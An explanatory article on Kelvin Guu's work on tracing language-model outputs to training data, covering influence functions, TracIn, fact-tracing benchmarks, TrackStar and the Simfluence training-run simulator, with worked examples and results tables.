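# Kelvin Guu's research on tracing model behavior to training data, and its use in auditing

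## Kelvin Guu and the question of which examples taught a model something

Kelvin Guu is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on language models, which learn to predict text from large collections of writing. Some of Guu's research is on training data attribution, the study of which training examples caused a model to produce a given output or behavior, and by how much. Attribution methods matter because a trained model is a long list of numbers with no record of where a particular answer came from. Guu co-wrote two papers in this field. The first, from 2022, tests whether existing methods can find the text that taught a model a fact. The second, from 2023, presents a way to predict how a model would have turned out after training on other examples or in another order.

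The two papers are a small share of Guu's output. Guu's page in the public computer science bibliography dblp, *Kelvin Guu*, listed 26 separate works up to November 2025, and the other 24 range from software that operates web pages to medical chatbots. Guu studied mathematics, took a doctorate in statistics at Stanford under the computer scientist Percy Liang, and joined Google in 2018. Albrecht and Qiu (2020) made Guu the first guest of their podcast for machine learning researchers, in the episode *Kelvin Guu, Google AI*. The occasion was a paper on a different way of knowing where a model gets its facts.

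That paper grew out of experiments with BERT, an early Google language model. In a podcast interview, No Priors' *Personalizing AI Models with Kelvin Guu, Staff Research Scientist, Google Brain* (2023), Guu recalled noticing that BERT contained a good deal of knowledge about the world that nobody had deliberately put there. This knowledge came from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, described two drawbacks of storing knowledge this way. A network has to grow to hold more facts, and it is hard to tell what knowledge the network contains or where it is stored.

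Their alternative, REALM, retrieves passages from a collection such as Wikipedia before filling a blank in a sentence, and processes them together with the sentence. Training raises a passage's retrieval score if the model fills the blank better with that passage than it does on average over the passages it might have retrieved, and lowers the score if the model does worse. REALM beat earlier systems on three question-answering benchmarks by 4 to 16 percentage points, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) counts it among the first systems to build retrieval into pre-training. Anyone can inspect the passages that REALM retrieved for an answer, but there is no such list for knowledge in the parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the network.

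Guu was also one of four lead contributors to FLAN, an early demonstration that a language model can learn to follow instructions in general. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) further trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as plain-language instructions, and tested it on kinds of task excluded from that training. Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Performance on the unseen tasks rose as the team added groups of training tasks, but they added the groups cumulatively, in a single order. They acknowledged that the experiment therefore could not answer an attribution question about whole datasets, namely which group helped which skill the most.

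### Two meanings of "attribution"

Guu has also worked on citation generation. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that researchers use "attribution" for both this and training data attribution, although the two techniques are entirely separate.

Citation generation looks for outside sources that support a claim. One good example is RARR, a system that Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built with Guu as a lead contributor. It works on text that another model has already written. A language model writes questions about each point in the text, a web search finds pages for each question, and the language model checks the text against the most relevant snippet. If the two disagree, it changes the text as little as it can to fix the disagreement. The user gets the revised text with up to five snippets as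 evidence. In one of the demonstrations that Gao and colleagues wrote for the system, a passage says that a sleeper's breathing switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that says about two hours, and the edit replaces the figure.

The reader now has a source for the two hours, though the source could still be wrong, and Gao and colleagues note that attribution does not entail correctness. The 45 minutes may have come from a web page in the training data, or the model may have mixed up two unrelated facts. RARR can't show which happened, because it searches the current web and doesn't examine the model's training. Even if a page states exactly what the model wrote, the model may never have trained on it. Guu's 2022 and 2023 papers are about where claims like the 45-minute figure come from.

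### Loss, gradient and influence

A training example for a language model is a piece of text in which the model has to predict a missing word or the next one. The loss measures how badly the model does, and is higher the less probability the model gave to the right word. For each example, the training procedure computes a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The procedure then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. A setting called the learning rate controls how far the parameters move.

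A language model uses the same parameters for every text, so a training step that improves its prediction of one sentence also changes its loss on all the others. To trace an output, a researcher treats it as the query and tracks the model's loss on it. A training example's influence is the change it causes in this loss. An example that lowers the loss is called a proponent, and one that raises it is called an opponent.

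Earlier work had called these examples helpful and harmful. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used neutral terms because the query may be mistaken. If the query is the claim about 45 minutes, its proponents are the texts that pushed the model toward an error, and a developer might well want to remove them.

### The retraining test and its cost

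Guu told No Priors that with infinite computing power, you would take the example out of the training set, retrain the entire model and see if the behavior changed. This retraining test gives the most direct evidence available because it compares a model trained on the example with one that wasn't.

Retraining is also too slow to repeat for each example. Koh and Liang (2017) called it "prohibitively slow" for the models of their day in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Liang is Guu's former adviser). For large language models, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) note in *Simfluence* that a single pre-training run may take months. At one month per run, testing a thousand suspect examples in sequence would take more than eighty years.

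Even with unlimited computing power, removing examples one at a time and retraining would be unreliable. Pruthi and colleagues observe that when a training set contains copies or near copies of a text, deleting one of them is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together have a real effect. Suppose a hundred web pages repeat the 45-minute figure. If a researcher removes any one of them, the model probably still produces the figure because of the other ninety-nine, so each page appears to have had no effect. Removing all hundred would reveal the effect, but the researcher would have to know which pages to remove. Even a researcher with enough computing power to retrain the model therefore first needs a less computationally demanding method to identify candidate pages.

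### Two formulas that avoid retraining

Koh and Liang took one such method, influence functions, from robust statistics and adapted it to modern machine learning. The idea is to give a training example very slightly more weight and to calculate how the finished model's parameters would shift in response, without training anything again. For a training example z and a query q, in the sign convention of Guu and colleagues, the score is

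influence(z, q) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

Here L is the loss, and ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are its gradients on the training example and on the query, both taken at the final parameters. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, scales down movement in directions where the loss on the training set would climb steeply, and scales up movement in directions where it would barely change. The small ᵀ only marks that the two gradients combine into a single number. A positive score means a proponent. Divided by the number of training examples, the score approximates how much the query's loss would rise if z were missing. (Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, so in their paper proponents come out negative.)

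Koh and Liang checked these predictions by actually retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and the predictions closely matched the results. The derivation assumes that the loss surface is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped loss surfaces, and Pruthi and colleagues object that developers rarely train them to anything close to a minimum. Koh and Liang found the estimates still useful on a small image network that broke the assumptions, which is encouraging, but that network was far simpler than a language model. The size of the Hessian is another difficulty. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product H⁻¹∇L(q) once and reusing it for every training example.

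Pruthi and colleagues' own method, TracIn, starts from the training run. Imagine recording the query's loss just before and just after every step that uses example z, and adding up the drops. If each step uses a single example, these sums have a pleasing property: over the whole training set they add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. But the scheme requires the query in advance, and people usually want to trace an output that they first saw after training was over. TracIn therefore estimates the drops afterward from checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training:

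TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(q, θₖ)

Here θₖ is the model's parameters at checkpoint k, and ηₖ is the learning rate at that checkpoint. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products, and Σ adds the results over all the checkpoints. The score is positive if the gradients point in similar directions, because a step that lowers the loss on z then also lowers the loss on q. It is negative if they point in opposite directions and zero if they are at right angles. Each term is multiplied by the learning rate because a longer step has a larger effect.

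Suppose a toy model has two parameters and one checkpoint, the query's gradient is (1, 2), and the learning rate is 0.1. Training on an example with gradient (2, 1) moves the parameters by −0.1 × (2, 1) = (−0.2, −0.1). This changes the query's loss by about 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.4, so the example is a proponent with a TracIn score of 0.4. Training on a second example, with gradient (−1, 0), moves the parameters by (0.1, 0). This raises the query's loss by about 0.1, so the second example is an opponent with a score of −0.1.

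The same numbers illustrate the effect of the Hessian. Suppose the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so that H⁻¹ multiplies the first entry of a gradient by a quarter and leaves the second unchanged. The first example's influence-function score is then 0.25 × 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, and the second's is −0.25. The proponent now counts for ten times as much as the opponent, up from four times under TracIn, because the opponent acts only through the first parameter, which the rest of the training data constrains more tightly. The two methods can therefore agree on which examples helped and which hurt but disagree on how much.

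These sums are approximate because they treat the loss as a straight line over each step, which is reasonable for small steps. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss. They also gave 10% of the images in a standard photo dataset wrong labels and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss, reasoning that a mislabeled image is an outlier and that training on it mostly helps the model predict that image's own label. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and for one other method. Finding wrong labels is useful, but it is easier than finding which of millions of documents led a model to produce a sentence. Both formulas also assume that the joint effect of several examples is the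 sum of their separate scores, an assumption Guu and colleagues dropped in 2023.

### What Guu wanted attribution for

In the 2023 interview Guu named two uses. One is practical, since a developer who knows which training data is valuable can "go out and get more of it." Guu has since worked on the choice of training data for Gemini, Google's family of language models. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the ones to train it on next. For example, once the model has learned the figure from the hundred pages about nostrils, another page adds almost nothing, however influential the earlier ones were. The same paper argues that the distinctive value of attribution is in explaining why some data worked.

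Guu's other use for tracing is to look for the sources of surprising outputs. Language models had recently produced a convincing imitation of a Linux terminal and a unicorn drawn in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the training set may have contained similar examples that nobody could find. Unless researchers can track such examples down, Guu said, they will never know whether models generalize or are "cleverly patching together what they know."

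A ranked list of proponents would settle some of these cases. If the top proponent is a nearly identical unicorn, the model probably copied it. If the list contains many weak proponents, including animal drawings and LaTeX manuals, it fits either of Guu's descriptions, and it is unclear whether any list could distinguish them. Guu called the attempt to simulate training "very early work." Safety came up only toward the end of the conversation, when Guu told aspiring researchers that the field would have to understand how these models work to improve safety and predictability.

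The 2022 paper begins with plain factual statements. They are an easier starting point than a unicorn, because a person can at least recognize a text that states the fact.

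## Tracing a model's factual statements to training text

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, with Guu as last author, used the term "fact tracing" for the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular factual statement. A text that states a fact isn't necessarily where the model learned it, so they arranged the training themselves.

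Guu and his coauthors took a trained model, found facts it got wrong, and trained it further on sentences stating those facts. They then tested whether each attribution method could identify the sentences behind each newly correct answer. Since the model answered incorrectly before training on those sentences and correctly afterward, the sentences should be the cause, so the methods' selections can be checked against them.

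### Real facts and invented facts

For real facts, Akyürek and colleagues used TREx, a collection of sentences from Wikipedia abstracts annotated with the facts they express. They blanked out the subject or object of a fact and trained the model to fill the gap, which gave 1.56 million training examples. The queries state the same facts in fixed templates, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___" (the BBC). An example counts as a true proponent if its sentence is annotated with the queried fact. The annotation identifies a supporting passage, a text that states or implies the fact, but does not show whether training on that passage lowered the model's loss.

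The model was mT5-base, a multilingual Google model with 580 million parameters. It had the right answer among its top three guesses for 24.3% of queries before the further training and 47.4% afterward. The main comparison covers only facts whose right answer was outside the top three before that training and ranked first after it.

Real facts have two drawbacks. An answer that the model ranked fourth counts as unknown, even though the model was close to giving it. The model can also infer one fact from another. It may learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that places his birth in Honolulu, but the annotations mostly identify literal statements. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built a second dataset of 50,000 invented facts, which link 5,000 made-up entities at random through 37 ordinary relations, as in "entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII". The model could not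 have learned these facts beforehand or inferred them from others. It answered none of the queries before training and 81% afterward.

### Scoring the methods

TracIn has to compute gradients for every example it ranks, and even a few hundred candidates took about 15 minutes per query. Akyürek and colleagues therefore had the methods rank only a short list of candidates for each query. The list contained all the true proponents, the top 100 hits from BM25, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random examples of any kind.

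BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, without using the model. It gives rare words more weight: among 1.56 million examples, a word that occurs in ten has about seventeen times the weight of a word that occurs in half, before adjustments for repetition and length. The short list includes BM25's best hits from the whole dataset, so BM25's score is the same as it would be on the whole dataset. The attribution methods have fewer wrong candidates to rank than they would in the whole dataset, so their scores are upper bounds on what they would score there.

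The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. Each query's score is 1 divided by the rank of the first true proponent in the method's ranking, and the MRR is the average of these scores. If the first true proponents for three queries are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Akyürek and colleagues multiply the MRR by 100, so they would report this as 58. Only the first true proponent affects a query's score, so a method can get a perfect MRR while missing most of the proponents.

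### Why the search formula won on real facts

On real facts, BM25 scored 77.6 without any tuning. TracIn scored 48.6 at checkpoints from the further training, although Akyürek and colleagues had tuned it extensively. Comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts scored 64.3, and adding those scores to TracIn's gave the best attribution result, 67.7.

That best result is odd because it used checkpoints from the original pre-training, before the model had trained on the benchmark's examples. Gradients at such a checkpoint can show that a sentence and a query would move the parameters in similar directions, but not what effect the sentence had when the model later trained on it.

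One query is about the instrument Kenneth Leighton plays, which is the piano. TracIn's top three sentences are about a school called Leighton Park, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road. BM25 finds a sentence about a prize-winning piece that Leighton wrote for piano. The benchmark counts this sentence as correct, even though it is about Leighton writing for the piano rather than playing it.

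BM25 has an advantage here because its query includes the answer. It searches for both "Kenneth Leighton" and "piano", and a sentence that contains both is likely to have the right annotation. *DataDignity* (2026) argues more broadly that word overlap makes many tests of this kind too easy. The invented dataset reduces the overlap by giving each relation two wordings and each entity four names, such as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". BM25 splits text at spaces, so it treats these as four unrelated words. On the invented facts, TracIn scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7. True proponents made up 99.5% of the top ten examples in TracIn's rankings and 52.0% in BM25's.

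The invented facts also avoid a problem that Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. If a model already gives the right word a probability close to 1, its loss and gradient on the fact are close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to trace. This is the right result for a sentence the model saw after it had already learned the fact, since that sentence contributed very little. But a researcher who computes gradients only at the end of training can also miss a sentence from which the model did learn the fact, because by then the model gives the right word a high probability. The real-fact dataset probably contains many sentences that contributed little, since mT5's pre-training text included all of Wikipedia.

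### A supporting passage need not be the cause

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, questioned the answer key. Their attribution method treats a neural network as if it were logistic regression, a much simpler model, with compressed gradients as its inputs. Statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of leaving one example out of such a model. TRAK applies a version of it and averages the scores over several trained models. On the real-fact benchmark, using a smaller mT5 with 300 million parameters, TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25.

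They then ran a retraining test on 50 facts that the model had learned during the further training. They removed the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact and repeated the training, which reduced accuracy on those facts by 34%. Removing BM25's top 500 for each fact reduced accuracy by 10%. Removing every example that the benchmark labels a true proponent reduced it by only 12%, so the models still gave most of the right answers after training on data in which no example was labeled as stating those facts.

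The experiment removed 17,914 examples for TRAK, 18,146 for BM25 and 10,780 for the labeled proponents. This difference could explain some of TRAK's lead over the labels, but not its lead over BM25, because slightly more examples were removed for BM25.

Park and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a fact from texts that don't state it by combining two other facts. A model trained on texts saying that the largest pyramid is in Giza, and that Giza is in Egypt, can name the country with the largest pyramid. It may also learn a pattern, so that "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it to call a person from Korea a Korean. Some of the labels may be wrong, though Park and colleagues doubt that errors explain the whole gap. Earlier training on Wikipedia is another possible explanation, since a model that could almost answer a question may have needed only some practice with the question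 format.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar removal test with planted errors, such as training texts in which Canada replaced Italy. Retraining without the examples that attribution methods ranked highest reduced the false answers more than retraining without those that baseline methods chose.

### TrackStar and a whole pre-training set

These experiments deal with a short round of extra training, but a language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts to pre-training text. Guu is not an author, but three of the five authors, Tolga Bolukbasi, Lucas Dixon and Ian Tenney, had written attribution papers with him. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a web collection of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).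 Their method, TrackStar, scored all 365 million passages in the collection for each query.

TrackStar converts each gradient into a shorter list of numbers, g, and compares the lists:

g(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

score(z, q) = g(z) · g(q) / (‖g(z)‖ ‖g(q)‖)

The calculation has four steps:

1. TrackStar divides each entry of the gradient by √V, the typical size of that entry during training. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, already keeps an estimate of V. This optimizer correction stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating every comparison.
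2. P is a table of random numbers that compresses the billions of entries to 65,536. This random projection roughly preserves how well two gradients align. TrackStar can store the result for each passage and reuse it for any later query, though the stored lists for the whole collection take up 87 terabytes.
3. R stands in for the Hessian of influence functions. Chang and colleagues estimate it from the gradients themselves and give heavy weight to those of the test queries. Multiplying by R^(−1/2) then scales down whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording "is located in the following country", and leaves more of what is specific to one fact.
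4. Dividing by the lengths ‖g(z)‖ and ‖g(q)‖ leaves only the angle between the two lists. Take two gradients, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their normalized score is 4/5. If the first were (20, 10), its TracIn score would be ten times as high, but the normalized score would still be 4/5.

Normalization improved retrieval most. On a test set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, plain gradient products had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.064. Normalization alone raised it to 0.266, and the full method reached 0.365.

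Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately. For support, they used mean reciprocal rank (MRR), counting a passage as a hit if it states or implies the fact. For influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for each of the top ten passages and averaged the results. This takes much less compute than retraining an 8-billion-parameter model, but it measures how a passage would affect the finished model, which may differ from the effect the passage had during training.

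Over the full collection of 365 million passages, BM25 was better at finding passages that supported the answer, with an MRR of 0.687 to TrackStar's 0.338. TrackStar's passages had more influence, raising the probability of the answer by 2.11% compared with 0.83% for BM25's. On the Wikipedia sentences, those with the right annotation raised it by only 0.52%, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90%. These results agree with TRAK's retraining test, though they come from a much larger model and a different measure.

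In a replication by Chang and colleagues, TRAK scored 0.401 on short candidate lists like those of 2022, but 0.001 when it had to rank all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the low score mainly to the lack of normalization and to a correction that TRAK applies to whole passages rather than single tokens. The 2022 evaluation was designed to give upper bounds on the scores of attribution methods, and TRAK's results show that such a bound can be far higher than the score in a full search.

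TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training, so the passages that influence a model and the passages that support its answers match more closely as models improve, though they did not fully converge. Some of the remaining differences make sense. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. For the statement that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage is about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw. Other differences look like noise, such as a comics podcast for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

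Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers that had been marked wrong, which is closer to what a developer looking for errors would do. TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer in 28.5% of these cases, but many of those answers were actually correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the answer key listed Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. More often, the top passages matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and other associations.

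### What changed in 2026

The scores from 2022 to 2024 apply only to the versions of the methods that were tested. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) found that small changes to the methods make a large difference to their scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues repeated TRAK's retraining test on the real-fact benchmark, removing 11,522 examples for every method. They also retrained models with nothing removed, and these answered only 86% of the 50 test facts correctly, because two training runs on the same data don't learn exactly the same facts. Park and colleagues had measured their drops from 100%, so the smaller drops may be partly or wholly due to this variation between runs.

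| Examples removed before retraining | Drop in accuracy, Park and colleagues | Drop in accuracy, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled true proponents | 12% | 9 points |
| BM25's picks | 10% | 15 points |
| TRAK's picks, as published | 34% | 8 points |
| TRAK's picks, with log-odds | not tested | 40 points |

The rerun confirms that the labeled proponents matter little. It does not reproduce TRAK's lead in its published form, perhaps because Yu and colleagues computed the scores from one model instead of averaging over several. TRAK did far better once they changed the loss behind its scores. If p is the probability that the model gives to the right token, the usual loss is −log p. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients differ only by a factor:

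∇L_usual = (1 − p) ∇L_log-odds

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Switching to log-odds recovers the signal from tokens the model has learned to predict confidently. This helps when the researcher computes gradients after the model has already learned a fact from a sentence. It doesn't help if the model could already predict the fact before training on that sentence, because the sentence isn't the source.

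Yu and colleagues also built a set of invented facts in which they could vary one property at a time. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to fifty, the share of the right documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to under 10%. The evidence for a fact sits in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. Using log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. BM25 still did very well on these documents, which share distinctive words with the queries.

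Removing the examples that TRAK picked with log-odds also reduced accuracy on other facts of the same type, by about 12 points. Some of these examples apparently teach the general form of an answer, as the Gerlaw City passage might. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that form strongly affected the gradients of question-and-answer training examples. Questions from different benchmarks had similar gradients if their answers shared a type of format, such as multiple choice. When the same questions were put in different types of format, their gradients had almost no similarity.

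Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested such methods, including a version of TrackStar, on small models trained from scratch. They trained each model with and without the texts that contain a certain fact or grammatical construction, to confirm that it had learned from those texts. They then checked whether the methods found those texts. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

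## Simulating training runs to predict the effect of examples

The attribution methods described so far give each training example one score per query, and most assume that these scores add up. In *Simfluence*, Guu and colleagues argue that they don't, because examples repeat one another and because what a model learns from an example depends on what it has already learned. They instead propose a training run simulator, a model of the training process that takes little compute to run. Given a list of training examples in a chosen order, it predicts the loss on the query after every step of the run.

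### Redundant examples

Suppose the hundred web pages that repeat the 45-minute figure together lower the loss on that claim by 3. Influence functions split the credit evenly among redundant examples, so each page gets a score of 0.03. A page with a minor but unique hint that lowers the loss by 0.05 then ranks above all hundred, and someone who reads only the top of the list misses the main source of the claim. The original form of TracIn, which adds up the drops in loss as they happen, instead gives most of the credit to whichever page the model trained on first, so shuffling the data would put a different page at the top.

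Guu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which influence functions systematically underestimated the effect of removing a group of examples. EK-FAC, a version of influence functions, also recovered fewer of the right documents with repetition in the test by Yu and colleagues (45%, down from 70%). This is weaker evidence about split credit, because Yu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to averaging scores over whole documents.

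### How the simulator works

Guu and colleagues' simulator, Simfluence-Linear, predicts the query's loss after each training step from the loss before it:

Lₜ = α Lₜ₋₁ + β

α = Σ Aᵢ and β = Σ Bᵢ, over the examples i in the batch

Lₜ is the query's loss after step t, and the batch is the set of examples the model trains on in that step. Each training example has a learned number A that multiplies the loss and a learned number B that is added to it.

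Suppose each training step uses one example and the loss starts at 4. One example halves the loss (A = 0.5, B = 0), and another subtracts 1 (A = 1, B = −1). Halving first takes the loss from 4 to 2 and then to 1, while subtracting first takes it from 4 to 3 and then to 1.5. Additive scores can't represent this difference because they give the same total in either order.

Multiplying the loss by A also lets the simulator handle repeated examples. Suppose the loss starts at 4 and the run includes ten copies of a page, each with A = 0.5 and B = 0. The first copy lowers the loss by 2, the second by 1 and the third by 0.5. After all ten, the loss is about 0.004. Simulating the run with one copy removed gives a final loss of about 0.008, which is almost the same. With all ten removed, the loss stays at 4. A retraining test would show the same pattern for near copies. An additive simulator in which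 each copy subtracts 1 would predict a final loss of −6, which is impossible.

These interpretations of A apply only when each step uses one example. In a batch of four, the values of A must add up to 1 to leave the loss unchanged, so the neutral value is 0.25. The simulator adds the effects within a batch, so it accounts for repetition across steps but not for two copies in the same batch.

### Fitting the numbers to past runs

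To find A and B, the developer needs records of past runs that show which examples each step used and the query's loss before and after the step. If each step used one example, the developer can plot the loss after the step against the loss before it and fit a straight line for each example. The line's slope is A and its intercept is B. Suppose an example once reduced the loss from 4 to 2.5 and another time from 2 to 1.5. Then A is (2.5 − 1.5) / (4 − 2) = 0.5, and B is 2.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5.

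This example pulls the loss toward 1. If the loss has already fallen to 0.4, the simulator predicts that the example will raise it to 0.7, so the same example is a proponent early in training and an opponent later. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) warns that influence can change sign in this way during training, and that opposite effects from different stages may cancel out in a summed score. Simfluence-Linear can represent a change of sign only if it depends on the query's current loss.

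For larger batches, a single regression estimates all the values of A and B together, with a penalty on large values to keep the estimates stable. Every example must appear at least twice in the runs used for fitting, because fitting a line requires two points. In Guu and colleagues' experiments, each example appeared about 20 to 50 times on average in those runs. The method needs no gradients or access to the model's parameters, and a simulation takes milliseconds.

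TracIn and influence functions are special cases of this simulator with α fixed at 1. If each step uses one example and only B is fitted, the best B is the average change in the query's loss over the steps that used that example. This is the original TracIn score, apart from the sign and the averaging. The checkpoint version of TracIn estimates these changes from gradients instead of observing them. Influence functions also use an estimated change, for one hypothetical step at the end of training that takes the curvature of the loss into account. All three methods therefore make predictions about training runs, and Guu and colleagues could test TracIn and Simfluence by comparing their predictions with real runs.

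### How well it predicted real runs

The experiments simulated fine-tuning, a short round of further training for a particular task. Guu and colleagues used T0, a model with 3 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions, and a version of T5 that had not. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), choosing the more plausible continuation of a sentence (COPA), and working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande).

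Guu and his colleagues trained the model 32 times for each combination of task, model and tuning method. Each RTE or COPA run used 64 examples drawn at random from a pool of 100, and went through them four times in batches of four. Winogrande runs used 1,024 examples from a pool of 1,536. The researchers used 20 runs to fit the simulator, two to set the penalty, and ten to test the simulator's predictions. They measured the squared error of the predicted loss, averaged over all steps. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true final losses across the test questions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

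The best results came from parameter-efficient tuning of T0, which changes only a small set of parameters. Simfluence-Linear had a rank correlation of 0.886 on COPA, and the checkpoint version of TracIn reached at most 0.469. On RTE, the correlations were 0.887 and at most 0.040. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with more elaborate optimizers. Guu and colleagues therefore rescaled TracIn's predicted losses to fit the true losses as closely as possible, but TracIn still had a larger squared error than Simfluence-Linear.

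Only part of the gain comes from multiplication. The additive version of Simfluence, which makes the same assumption as TracIn but uses observed losses instead of gradient estimates, already reached rank correlations of 0.786 on COPA and 0.543 on RTE. The table gives the correlations for all seven settings.

| Task | Model and tuning | Additive only | Multiplicative only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
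| COPA | T0, parameter-efficient | 0.786 | 0.763 | 0.886 |
| COPA | T0, full | 0.278 | 0.629 | 0.628 |
| COPA | T5, full | 0.368 | 0.672 | 0.565 |
| RTE | T0, parameter-efficient | 0.543 | 0.599 | 0.887 |
| RTE | T0, full | 0.451 | 0.609 | 0.813 |
| RTE | T5, full | 0.122 | 0.086 | 0.399 |
| Winogrande | T5, full | 0.256 | 0.339 | 0.383 |

Full tuning of T5, which changes all the parameters, gave correlations of only 0.38 to 0.57. In this setting, the purely multiplicative version did better than the full simulator on COPA. Guu and colleagues have no explanation for the differences between settings.

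The rank correlation is also a weaker test than it looks. It compares test questions within a run, so a simulator can score well by predicting which questions end up with a high loss, and some questions may be hard whichever examples the model trains on. Simfluence fits separate numbers for each question and starts from that question's true initial loss, so it could learn which questions are hard without learning much about individual training examples. Comparing it with a forecast that ignores the training examples and repeats each question's average loss from past runs would be a good check, but Guu and colleagues report no such comparison. Their plots of individual questions are more convincing. In runs not used for fitting, the simulator predicted many of the sudden rises and falls in loss, which an average over differently shuffled runs would mostly smooth out.

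### What the simulator can't do

Guu and colleagues acknowledge that Simfluence-Linear needs two numbers, A and B, per training example for every query. For the 365 million passages that TrackStar searched, that would be 730 million numbers for a single query. They also acknowledge that it can't simulate a run that includes an example absent from the past runs, since it has no A or B for that example.

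The simulator also cannot represent a fact that a model learns only by combining examples. For instance, a model might learn that Paris is in Europe from one text that places Paris in France and another that places France in Europe. The simulator's only record of earlier training is the query's current loss, so if the first text leaves that loss unchanged, the simulator cannot account for the second text becoming more useful. It ignores the learning rate and the state of the optimizer too.

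The most serious limit is the need for repeated runs. But developers often fine-tune a model several times anyway, so recording some extra losses adds little work. Guu and colleagues say this doesn't apply to pre-training, which takes too long to repeat. They also describe a variant that estimates the losses from saved checkpoints, as TracIn does, but they tested only its additive form, which is the same as TracIn.

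### GPTfluence and later work on order

*On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) follows a suggestion from the Simfluence paper and introduces GPTfluence, a simulator that calculates A and B from the texts themselves. An existing language model turns the training example and the query into lists of numbers, and learned weights combine the two lists into A and B. One simulator with 11.4 million trainable parameters can therefore handle any pair of texts, including new ones.

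Researchers tested GPTfluence on models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, trained on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, GPTfluence had an average rank correlation of 0.981, compared with 0.880 for Simfluence. When they fine-tuned a model with 410 million parameters on one task at a time, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.933 for GPTfluence and 0.931 for Simfluence, though GPTfluence had a smaller squared error.

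The results on new texts are mixed. In fine-tuning on RTE, the correlation was 0.913 when only the training examples were new to the simulator, but about zero when the test questions were new. One would expect this if the simulator had mostly learned which questions are hard. In training on mixed instructions, the correlation for RTE was about zero whether the new texts were training examples, questions or both. GPTfluence therefore doesn't need separate numbers for each example, but it only partly handles unseen examples, and it still cannot predict results for a query that nobody thought of before the runs.

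Chai and colleagues also flipped 40% of the labels in a training set and used GPTfluence to look for the wrong ones. It found about as many as random selection did and slightly fewer than TracIn, although correcting the examples it picked improved the model's accuracy more. GPTfluence can take several past losses into account instead of one, but past losses don't show which facts the model has learned, so the Paris problem remains. GPTfluence also still assumes that the effects of the examples in a batch add up, and the project took 352 training runs.

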